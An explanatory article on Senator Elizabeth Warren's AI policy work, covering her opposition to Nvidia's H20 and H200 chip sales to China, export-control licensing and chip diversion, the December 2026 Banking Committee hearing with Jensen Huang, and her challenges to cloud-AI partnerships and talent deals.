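# Elizabeth Warren on AI chip exports to China, AI market concentration and military AI

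## Warren's career, her antitrust agenda and the powers she has

Elizabeth Warren is a Democratic United States senator from Massachusetts and one of Congress's most persistent critics of large technology companies. Since 2023 much of her criticism has concerned artificial intelligence. She has opposed the sale of advanced AI chips to China by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them. She has also questioned the deals that tie AI developers to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and challenged the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. Since January 2025 she has been the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Banking Committee. The post brings her much publicity but very little power to compel anyone. That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate.

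### From bankruptcy law to the Senate

Warren taught bankruptcy law for more than thirty years, most recently at Harvard. She, the sociologist Teresa Sullivan and the legal scholar Jay Westbrook studied court files to find out who went bankrupt. In *As We Forgive Our Debtors* (1989), they reported that the debtors were largely middle-class people whose incomes had collapsed or fluctuated, rather than spendthrifts or cheats. Warren then turned to lenders, and her 2007 essay *Unsafe at Any Rate* proposed a federal agency that would check mortgages and credit cards for hidden dangers, much as regulators already checked household appliances such as toasters.

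Warren gained a public role during the financial crisis as chair of a five-member panel overseeing the bank rescue. Congress set up the panel in October 2008, when it authorised $700 billion for the rescue, to monitor how the Treasury spent the money. In February 2009 the panel estimated that the Treasury had overpaid by $78 billion, spending $254 billion on bank shares and other securities worth about $176 billion. The panel could hold hearings and ask agencies for data, but it had no subpoena power, so Warren relied on published reports and on questioning officials on camera. She has worked in much the same way in the Senate minority.

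In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which her essay had proposed under another name. President Obama put her in charge of setting it up, then nominated someone else to run it because Senate Republicans would not accept her. She ran for the Senate instead, won in November 2012 and took her seat in January 2013.

Warren carried over from those years an argument about who bears risk. If a bank is so large that its collapse would bring down other firms, lenders expect the government to rescue it, so they charge it less interest than its risks warrant. This encourages the bank to borrow more and take more risks, since its owners keep the gains while the public covers the worst losses. On this view, size is a problem in itself, even when customers are content with the service. As a remedy, Warren, the Republican John McCain and others introduced a bill in 2013 to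 separate ordinary deposit-taking from investment banking again, as American law had done from 1933 until 1999. The Senate never voted on it, but the same reasoning reappears in her plans for technology companies and, later, in her letters about cloud partnerships, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that buys its computing.

### Two plans for the technology platforms

Warren published her plan to break up the largest technology companies in March 2019, while running for president. She proposed a law covering companies with at least $25 billion in yearly global revenue that ran an online marketplace, an exchange or another platform connecting third parties. The law would have classed these platforms as "platform utilities" and barred their owners from also owning businesses that used them. Owners would also have had to treat all users fairly and could not have passed users'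 data to others. Amazon, for example, would have had to separate its marketplace from its own-brand goods business. Smaller platforms with at least $90 million in revenue would have had to treat users fairly but would not have had to split up. Warren also promised to appoint regulators who would use existing law to try to undo completed mergers, including Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and Google's purchase of the advertising firm DoubleClick.

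Warren compared the platforms to a baseball umpire who owns one of the teams. Amazon sees every rival's sales on its marketplace and decides whose product appears first, so it can copy a product that sells well and rank the original below its own version.

Her critics, many of them economists and antitrust lawyers, replied that shops have always sold their own brands alongside other companies', usually for less, and that shoppers benefit. A ban would take away those savings whether or not the platform had cheated anyone. The objection is weaker when sellers have no other platform to sell on, as Warren assumed was the case with Amazon. But her proposal used revenue rather than market power to decide which platforms to cover, so it would also have applied to Walmart's online marketplace, even though Walmart was the challenger in that market.

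Warren left the presidential race in March 2020, and the plan went no further under her name. House Democrats wrote a similar separation rule into the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but the full House never voted on it. The effort to undo mergers, the other half of her plan, also failed in the case that mattered most to her. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, which had sued to make Facebook's parent company, Meta, give up Instagram and WhatsApp.

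In July 2023 Warren and Lindsey Graham, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The bill would have created a five-member bipartisan commission to regulate online platforms and required the dominant ones to hold a federal licence, which the commission could have revoked for repeated and serious misconduct. The commission would also have reviewed the platforms' acquisitions, stopped them from favouring their own products, and enforced new duties on privacy and on how they handle users' posts. Graham was more interested in children's safety online and in users who had no way to appeal when a platform removed their posts. Warren knew the licensing model from banking, where a firm needs a charter to operate and a supervisor monitors it continuously, whereas an antitrust suit comes years after the harm.

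Opponents of the bill objected above all to the licence. They argued that a company that needs the government's permission to exist would hesitate to host speech the government dislikes, even if nobody threatened to revoke its licence. Supporters replied that the commission would be independent and split between the parties. That defence looks weaker since March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the FTC, an agency with the same bipartisan design. The bill never reached a committee vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

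### What she can do from the minority

Most of Warren's work on AI takes the form of oversight letters, which are written requests for information that the recipient is usually free to ignore. In a typical letter from March 2026, she asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a copy of the Pentagon's agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI, all communications about it, and an account of the safeguards (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok*, 2026). She gave him two weeks, but he would face no penalty for missing the deadline. The executive branch has long held that a ranking member writing alone does not speak for the committee, and that agencies may answer such letters as they see fit.

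Warren's letters still have some effect. They put questions on the public record, reporters cover them, and a company that answers commits itself to an account that others can later check. Refusing to answer is also awkward for a company, though how awkward depends on whether anyone else in Congress cares.

Warren has stronger powers in committee. She can question any witness in five-minute rounds and submit written questions afterward. The committee's rules, which its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, placed in the Congressional Record (2025), require witnesses to answer those questions within 45 days of appearing. She votes on nominees, including the president's choice to run the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. She can also introduce bills, but the majority decides which get a vote.

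A senator who does not control the agenda often has the best chance of passing a measure by attaching it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a measure that would fail on its own can become law as part of one. House and Senate negotiators can also remove the measure when they settle the final text in private.

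Warren cannot by herself force anyone to produce documents or testify. The Banking Committee's rules allow a subpoena if the chairman and the ranking member agree on it or a majority of the committee votes for it. A formal investigation needs the approval of the full Senate, the full committee, or the chairman and ranking member together. Warren can deny Scott her agreement and make him seek a vote, but she cannot start a subpoena or a formal investigation over his objection unless some Republicans join her. The notice for the committee's December 2026 hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, lists 13 Republican and 11 Democratic members, so she would need at least two Republicans if everyone voted.

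That December hearing, at which Nvidia's chief executive testified, also showed how the committee can compel testimony. Lotz and Pantazi reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (2026) that the Republican Thom Tillis asked the committee to authorise a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to testify on 17 December as promised. The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible opposition, and left the decision to issue the subpoena to Scott.

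The one exception is in export-control law, which entitles the ranking member of the responsible committee to request Commerce Department licensing records without the chairman's consent. Warren has invoked this right over Nvidia's sales to China.

### Why Banking and Armed Services matter

The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* give the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, as well as subjects such as deposit insurance and nursing home construction. Any Senate bill to tighten or loosen the chip rules would therefore normally start at Banking, which also handles routine oversight of BIS. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over export controls.

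Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. A company seeking a licence applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as a limit on quantity. BIS reviews each application under a policy it has set in advance for that product and destination, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. An administration can therefore allow or block sales of a chip to China without asking Congress, which is why Warren's arguments over Nvidia have so often been with the Commerce Department.

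Warren also sits on the Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and drafts the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act. She is not the ranking member there, but she can offer amendments while the committee drafts the bill, before it reaches the other senators. Subpoenas are harder to get than at Banking. The Congressional Research Service found in *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) that Armed Services requires a majority of its members to authorise every subpoena, whereas at Banking the chairman and ranking member can settle the matter between themselves.

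Neither committee handles antitrust. The Judiciary Committee does, and Warren has no seat on it. She has to try to influence mergers mainly by writing to the agencies that review them, the FTC and the Justice Department. Companies planning a deal above a set value, roughly $130 million in 2026, must notify both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, while one of them decides whether to investigate further. To block a deal, the agency must persuade a judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition. The system works best on outright purchases. A cloud company that takes a minority stake in an AI developer, or hires away its founders, may not have to file.

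### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026. Their new majority will be 56 seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus's *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), which also named Warren chair of the Democratic Steering Committee. This party body has traditionally handled Democrats' committee assignments. The position makes her the third-ranking Senate Democrat, according to Hindustan Times' *Elizabeth Warren named third-ranking Senate Democrat as party prepares to take majority* (2026).

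The Banking Committee matters more for her work on AI. In November, Roberts (2026) wrote in *The crypto world braces for Elizabeth Warren's return. Has anything changed?* that Warren was widely expected to become the committee's chair, though the party had not confirmed it. A chair calls the hearings, chooses most of the witnesses and decides which bills come up. If the committee keeps its current subpoena rule, Warren as chair would still need the senior Republican's agreement or a majority vote to issue a subpoena, but Democrats will have the majority.

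Passing laws will remain difficult. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by refusing to end debate. Democrats will be four votes short, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. The party also doesn't seem ready to change the rule. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) noted that Schumer had just beaten Chris Van Hollen, a challenger for the leadership who wanted to change how the filibuster works.

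Roberts expected Warren's first moves against the cryptocurrency industry to be largely symbolic, because Trump's appointees will still run the financial agencies. The same reasoning applies to BIS, which will still decide who gets a licence. But as chair, Warren would have a much better chance of getting documents out of Nvidia than out of the Commerce Department, because the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena if a company defies it. The statute that allows this excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity, and a criminal referral against one of them would go to the president's own Justice Department.

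## Nvidia's chip sales to China

Warren's dispute with Nvidia began over R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to the best American models, even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 3 February Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary. They asked him to fix the failures in export controls that R1 had exposed and to stop sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

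DeepSeek had bought most of its chips legally. According to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, DeepSeek trained R1 and an earlier model, V3, largely on Nvidia's H800 and H20. The H800 was a slightly modified version of Nvidia's flagship H100, made to comply with the 2022 rules. When the government banned the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia released the H20, which complied with the new rules. R1 was therefore better evidence that the government's limits were badly drawn than that smugglers were evading them.

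### The H20 and the limit on speed

On 14 April 2025 Warren released a letter urging Lutnick to restrict the H20 at once. The Commerce Department had reportedly paused a plan to do so after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1-million-a-head dinner with President Trump and promised to build more data centres in the United States. Warren argued that the H20 was well suited to running reasoning models, that Chinese orders were using up chips that American companies needed, and that several of the Chinese buyers had ties to the military (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

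Warren's technical argument is sound. Export rules scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which controls began for a chip of the H20's size. The score ignored memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, which is higher on the H20 than on the H100.

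| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |

Bandwidth matters because a model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the learned numbers that define it, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much at most 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 less than a thousandth of a second, so its slow processor adds little delay. The H20 therefore generates the answer almost 20% faster than the H100, even though it has only 15% of the H100's processing speed.

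The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip answers many users at once, because it reads the model once for all of them. Beyond a few dozen users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster. Long chains of reasoning favour the H20 again, because the chip must also keep rereading its stored record of each user's text. Training a new model is mostly arithmetic, and the H100 does it more than six times as fast.

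Warren's argument about supply was weaker. She cited Chinese orders worth at least $16 billion, which she put at more than a million H20s, while Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips were sold out until the end of 2025. American companies were waiting for Blackwell chips, and few wanted a chip that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down, so making fewer H20s would have helped them only if it freed something Blackwell chips also needed, such as memory or factory time. Warren cited industry observers who feared that H20s would take such resources from Blackwell chips, but she gave no figures, and Nvidia later denied that the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips.

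The government restricted the H20 that month, but not because of her letter. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that officials had informed it of the new licence requirement on 9 April, five days before Warren released the letter.

In May she and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Huang about a research centre that Nvidia reportedly planned to open in Shanghai. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they asked whether Nvidia meant to use the centre to make chips more capable while keeping them just under the export limits. Nvidia had already said it was not sending chip designs to China.

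### The July reversal and military use

The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would license H20 sales. Warren responded that American companies should not help China use the technology in ways that harm US security (Borter, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Criticized by Sen. Warren*, 2025). On 28 July she and four other Democratic senators, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, asked Lutnick to reverse the decision. According to *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision to Resume AI Chip* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025), they argued that the administration itself had treated the H20 as a serious security risk in April, and that China's eagerness to buy it showed that Chinese companies could not make an equivalent. They also objected to using export controls as leverage in trade talks.

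Nvidia replied that the H20 does not add to anyone's military capability. Huang has also argued that China's military would avoid American chips for security reasons, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren demands Nvidia CEO testify after Trump moves to allow H200*. His argument is plausible for missiles and warships, since no army wants to depend on parts its main rival could tamper with or cut off, but it is less convincing for cyber operations, surveillance or weapons design, which can run in an ordinary commercial data centre.

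In her letters, Warren relies on the buyers' military ties and on official warnings. She does not trace a licensed chip to a Chinese military system. That link would be hard to prove, because Nvidia cannot normally see what a customer's data centre is running, or for whom.

### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Warren and other Senate Democrats objected that the government was giving up a security advantage in return for what amounted to a sales commission.

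A licence is supposed to depend on whether a sale is safe. A payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous sale safer, and the government has no security reason to charge for a safe one. A share of revenue also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales. Trump defended the arrangement by saying that the H20 was obsolete and that the country should get something in return for allowing its sale.

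The deal's legal basis was also weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The payments would be hard to defend as voluntary if a company made them to get a licence. Nvidia had paid nothing by late August, when its finance chief said that it had not shipped any H20s under the new licences and that the government had not put the 15% into a regulation.

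That December, the administration allowed sales of the more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share, and changed how it would collect the money. Most of these chips come from Taiwan. Under the plan Asianet Newsable described, they would pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as an import tariff. This avoids the ban on export taxes but doesn't address the objection to selling licences. It is unclear how much the government has collected.

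### The H200

Warren had tried to prevent Trump's H200 decision. In a letter of 3 December 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that the Justice Department had just charged people with smuggling the same chips that the administration was considering selling. Trump announced his approval five days later, within hours of another Justice Department announcement, about a smuggling network it had shut down. The department described the network's chips as "integral to modern military applications".

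Warren and six other Democratic senators sent Lutnick twelve questions on 12 December. They asked how many H200s he planned to approve, which law allowed the 25% fee, and whether he would license sales to DeepSeek. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they also complained of the appearance of corruption, citing Huang's private lobbying and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom. Eastern Mirror reported that Warren separately urged Congress to pass a law restraining the administration and to make Huang testify under oath.

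Warren's case was stronger against the H200 than against the H20. The H200 matches the H100's processing speed, so it is good for training models as well as running them. American companies and universities also buy it, so a chip sold to China could otherwise have gone to one of them. Alper reports in *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* that Nvidia said its sales to China would be small compared with its sales to American customers, and that critics of the decision were in effect helping foreign competitors. The licensing rule that Commerce issued in January 2026 partly addressed the concern about supply. It capped a chip's sales to China at half of its sales to American customers and required exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones.

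### China's own chips

Nvidia argues more broadly that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds AI on American technology, as Huang (2026) told the Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang*. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write for its software, which makes switching harder. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, their money and engineering effort go to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, whose products then improve faster.

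Evidence from late 2026 supports both sides. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it supports Warren's view that China is short of computing power and that large sales of H200s would help it. But DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The H20 was good at running models, so Chinese companies now need it less.

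Huang's argument also assumes that China would let its companies stay dependent on Nvidia. After the United States cleared the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities warned companies against buying American chips, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. If the Chinese government wants to replace Nvidia regardless of US policy, selling more chips may delay the change slightly but is unlikely to prevent it.

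### Diversion and the demand for records

In 2026 Warren focused increasingly on diversion, in which controlled chips reach forbidden buyers through smugglers, shell companies or third countries. On 1 June she wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to the head of its board's audit committee. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists the criminal cases she cited, which involved $160 million in H100 and H200 chips and $510 million in servers. She contrasted these with Huang's public statement that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The cases contradicted him, but prosecutors brought them against alleged smugglers and did not accuse Nvidia of taking part. A week later Huang declined an invitation to testify at a hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on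 NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026).

Warren had more leverage over the Commerce Department because section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act entitled her to its licensing records. In December 2025, she and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked it to request the H200 licence records. They received information on the first approval nearly two months late, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration's Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*. The law also barred them from publishing the details unless the committee decided that secrecy was against the national interest.

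On 23 July 2026 she used the same provision to ask about a different gap in the rules, explained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026). Huawei had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In January 2025 the Biden administration responded by telling chip factories to presume that any advanced chip they exported needed a licence, unless they had vetted the customer. That presumption depended on a separate rule requiring licences worldwide, which the Trump administration then stopped enforcing. Warren argued that a factory could again supply an unvetted middleman in a third country. No answer from Commerce has become public.

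On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records for Nvidia's H200s and comparable AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Mast said Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, although every application had rated the risk of diversion as low. The stock analyst Stacy Rasgon thought the totals showed restraint, since Commerce had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested.

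### The hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang finally testified before the Banking Committee on 3 December. By then both parties were asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. They were asking partly because of reports that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Warren (2026), in *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, said that the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him.

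Warren accused Huang of lying when he played down the military risk. She said Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", some of them to Chinese military companies. She named no source, but the number is close to the total Mast had released two weeks earlier, which counts approvals rather than sales and includes AMD's chips. A Commerce official said in July that "very few" had shipped, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

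Nvidia's revenue also suggests a much smaller number. Inquisitr reported that the company took in $2.4 billion in a quarter from sales of H200s and related chips in China. Spread over 879,000 chips, that is about $2,700 each, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Warren's figure would be easier to defend if it also included the H20s Nvidia sold in earlier years.

Her point about military companies has better support. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to China's military, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after Commerce had cleared their licences. Being on the list does not prove that a company would pass its chips to the army.

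Huang gave up his earlier position on smuggling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed companies further down the supply chain and said Nvidia had complied with the law. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

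That denial does not rule out carelessness. Under the export rules, a company can be held to have known something if it was aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Huang testified that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed but came to feel that the company "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. Whether Nvidia can be held to have known depends largely on when it became suspicious and what the government had told it by then. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia to find out, Gioino reported in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

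Warren also alleged corruption. She listed Huang's gifts and access to Trump, and said Commerce had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. Huang confirmed he had given $25 million towards the ballroom and attended the $1 million dinner. Neither fact shows that Trump approved the sales in return.

On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But the department is still investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

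### The bills in Congress

Warren told the hearing that she was working to pass new chip restrictions this year, after Nvidia had lobbied successfully to keep them out of the previous defence bill. The main proposal left out was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

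Supporters of tighter controls have focused on two measures for the fiscal 2027 bill. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location verification and companies to report signs of diversion. Nvidia opposes a requirement of this kind but has developed its own tracking software, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept the software, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

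The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced chips to China. Congress could then vote to block them, much as it can with large arms sales. The president could veto that decision, so stopping a sale he supported would usually take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Both bills have support from Republicans and Democrats, but neither had become law by 5 December 2026.

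## AI partnerships, talent deals and the costs to the public

Within the United States, Warren worries most that a few large companies will gain control of AI through deals that antitrust agencies never review. Some are cloud partnerships, in which Amazon, Google or Microsoft invests in an AI developer that rents computers from the investor. Others are talent deals, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the firm. Warren also argues that the public is bearing costs and risks that the industry should bear.

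### How a cloud partnership works

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which most developers rent. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

Much of the money comes back to the investor. Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for shares in a developer, which agrees to spend $800 million on the investor's cloud. If that service costs $500 million to provide, the cloud company makes a $300 million profit on it, which reduces the overall cost of the shares to $700 million. An investor with no cloud business would have to pay the full $1 billion, so the cloud company can afford to outbid it. The advantage shrinks if the cloud company could have rented the same computers to someone else.

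The developer then finds it harder to leave. Its engineers adapt their software to the investor's computers, sometimes to chips that only the investor makes, and would have to redo much of that work if the developer switched providers. The contract may commit the developer to further spending or give the investor exclusive rights to the developer's models. The investor may also learn about the developer's technology and sales, which is a problem if the investor sells competing models, as Google does.

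### The partnership letters and the FTC's study

In July 2024 Warren and two other Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Peter Welch of Vermont, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act. They argued that the largest technology companies were using partnerships, shareholdings and cloud credits to entrench themselves in generative AI, according to *Welch, Wyden, Warren Urge Biden Administration to Crack Down on Big Tech* (Office of Sen. Peter Welch, 2024).

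In April 2025 Warren and Wyden wrote to Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Google and Anthropic. They asked how much the developers had paid for computing, whether the investors had exclusive rights to license the models, and whether the companies shared staff, and gave them two weeks to answer. The Hill's *Democrats demand information from Microsoft, Google on AI deals* (2025) reported that Microsoft declined to comment and that the other three companies did not immediately respond.

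Warren and Wyden's most serious accusation was that some people had sat on the boards of a cloud company and an AI developer at the same time. The Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (2025) called this a "blatant violation" of antitrust law but named nobody. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI until 2023. The law forbids anyone to be a director of two competing companies, so the accusation depends on whether Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors at the time. Google's influence over Anthropic was harder to show. The Hill noted that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes or board seat.

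The FTC had already studied these partnerships, using its power to demand documents from the companies. Weber and Levesque's *Cloud service-AI partnerships* summarises the report that FTC staff published in January 2025. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion. In return, the cloud companies received shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity and a say in decisions. The staff warned that the deals could make it costlier for developers to switch cloud providers, restrict other companies' access to computing and engineers, and give the investors sensitive information.

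The study supports Warren's account of how the partnerships work. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the staff described how the deals might affect competition but did not establish that any had raised prices. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible harms as too speculative. President Trump took office three days later and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman.

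Warren and Wyden also said that the partnerships circumvented antitrust law. None of the companies had notified the agencies of these investments beforehand, but Weber and Levesque explain that the rules did not require it. Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, which was exempt anyway as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Investors do not have to report these notes until they convert. These exemptions are a good reason to change the reporting rules.

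Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at all three partnerships and did not open an in-depth investigation of any. In 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify for review. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. The CMA was deciding whether it had the power to review the deals, so it did not settle whether the partnerships harm competition. It has since concluded a separate investigation of the cloud market and opened one into Microsoft's software licensing, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

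### Did the partnerships create rivals?

Defenders say the partnerships have increased competition. Few other investors could have paid for the computing that Anthropic and OpenAI needed, and both now compete with their investors' own models. Ferguson wrote in his partial dissent that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies.

The developers have also become less dependent on one supplier. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it gave up that exclusivity but kept the right to match rivals' offers of new capacity. It gave up that right in October, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, which already used both Amazon and Google, agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which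 planned to invest up to $5 billion in return.

A developer with several suppliers can bargain, so Warren's argument about lock-in was weaker by the end of 2025 than when she wrote her letters. Her argument about concentration is stronger. The developers have brought competition to the market for AI models, but much of their spending on computing goes to the same three cloud companies. An investor that owns part of a rival also gains when the rival does well, so it has less reason to undercut the rival's prices.

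### How a talent deal avoids review

Companies must notify the antitrust agencies of large deals only when they buy "assets or stock", as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains. Neither hiring people nor taking a non-exclusive licence normally counts as buying an asset.

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, shows how this works. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the staff it was hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The payments totalled more than five times that year's reporting threshold of $119.5 million, but Microsoft got the technology and most of the staff without buying Inflection, which continued to exist as a company.

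The CMA treated the deal as a merger anyway, then cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. A regulator can therefore review a talent deal as a merger, but it may still find no harm.

In their July 2024 letter, Warren, Wyden and Welch asked the agencies to investigate Amazon's deal with Adept, a start-up that had announced about 66% of its employees were moving to Amazon. News of an informal FTC inquiry came within a week. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) said the letter had prompted it. It may have, but the FTC had already begun investigating the Inflection deal a month before the letter.

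The three senators wrote to the agencies again on 4 February 2026 about three newer deals. Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google had paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its founders. Nvidia had made a $20 billion deal with Groq, a chip start-up.

Scale AI is their clearest example of a start-up suffering after a talent deal. Google, which was its largest customer, left along with many others because they now saw it as part of a competitor. Scale AI cut 200 jobs within weeks. But the customers could leave only because they had alternatives, so the damage to Scale AI does not prove that its market became less competitive.

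Warren and colleagues also pointed to a federal rule that could close the gap. It tells the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid reporting a merger and to judge the substance of the deal instead. It is hard to prove why the companies chose that structure, since a company can have ordinary business reasons for wanting a licence and new engineers.

### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Nvidia licensed the designs in December 2025 and hired Groq's founder, its president and other staff. On 23 March 2026 Warren and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Huang whether he had structured the deal to avoid review.

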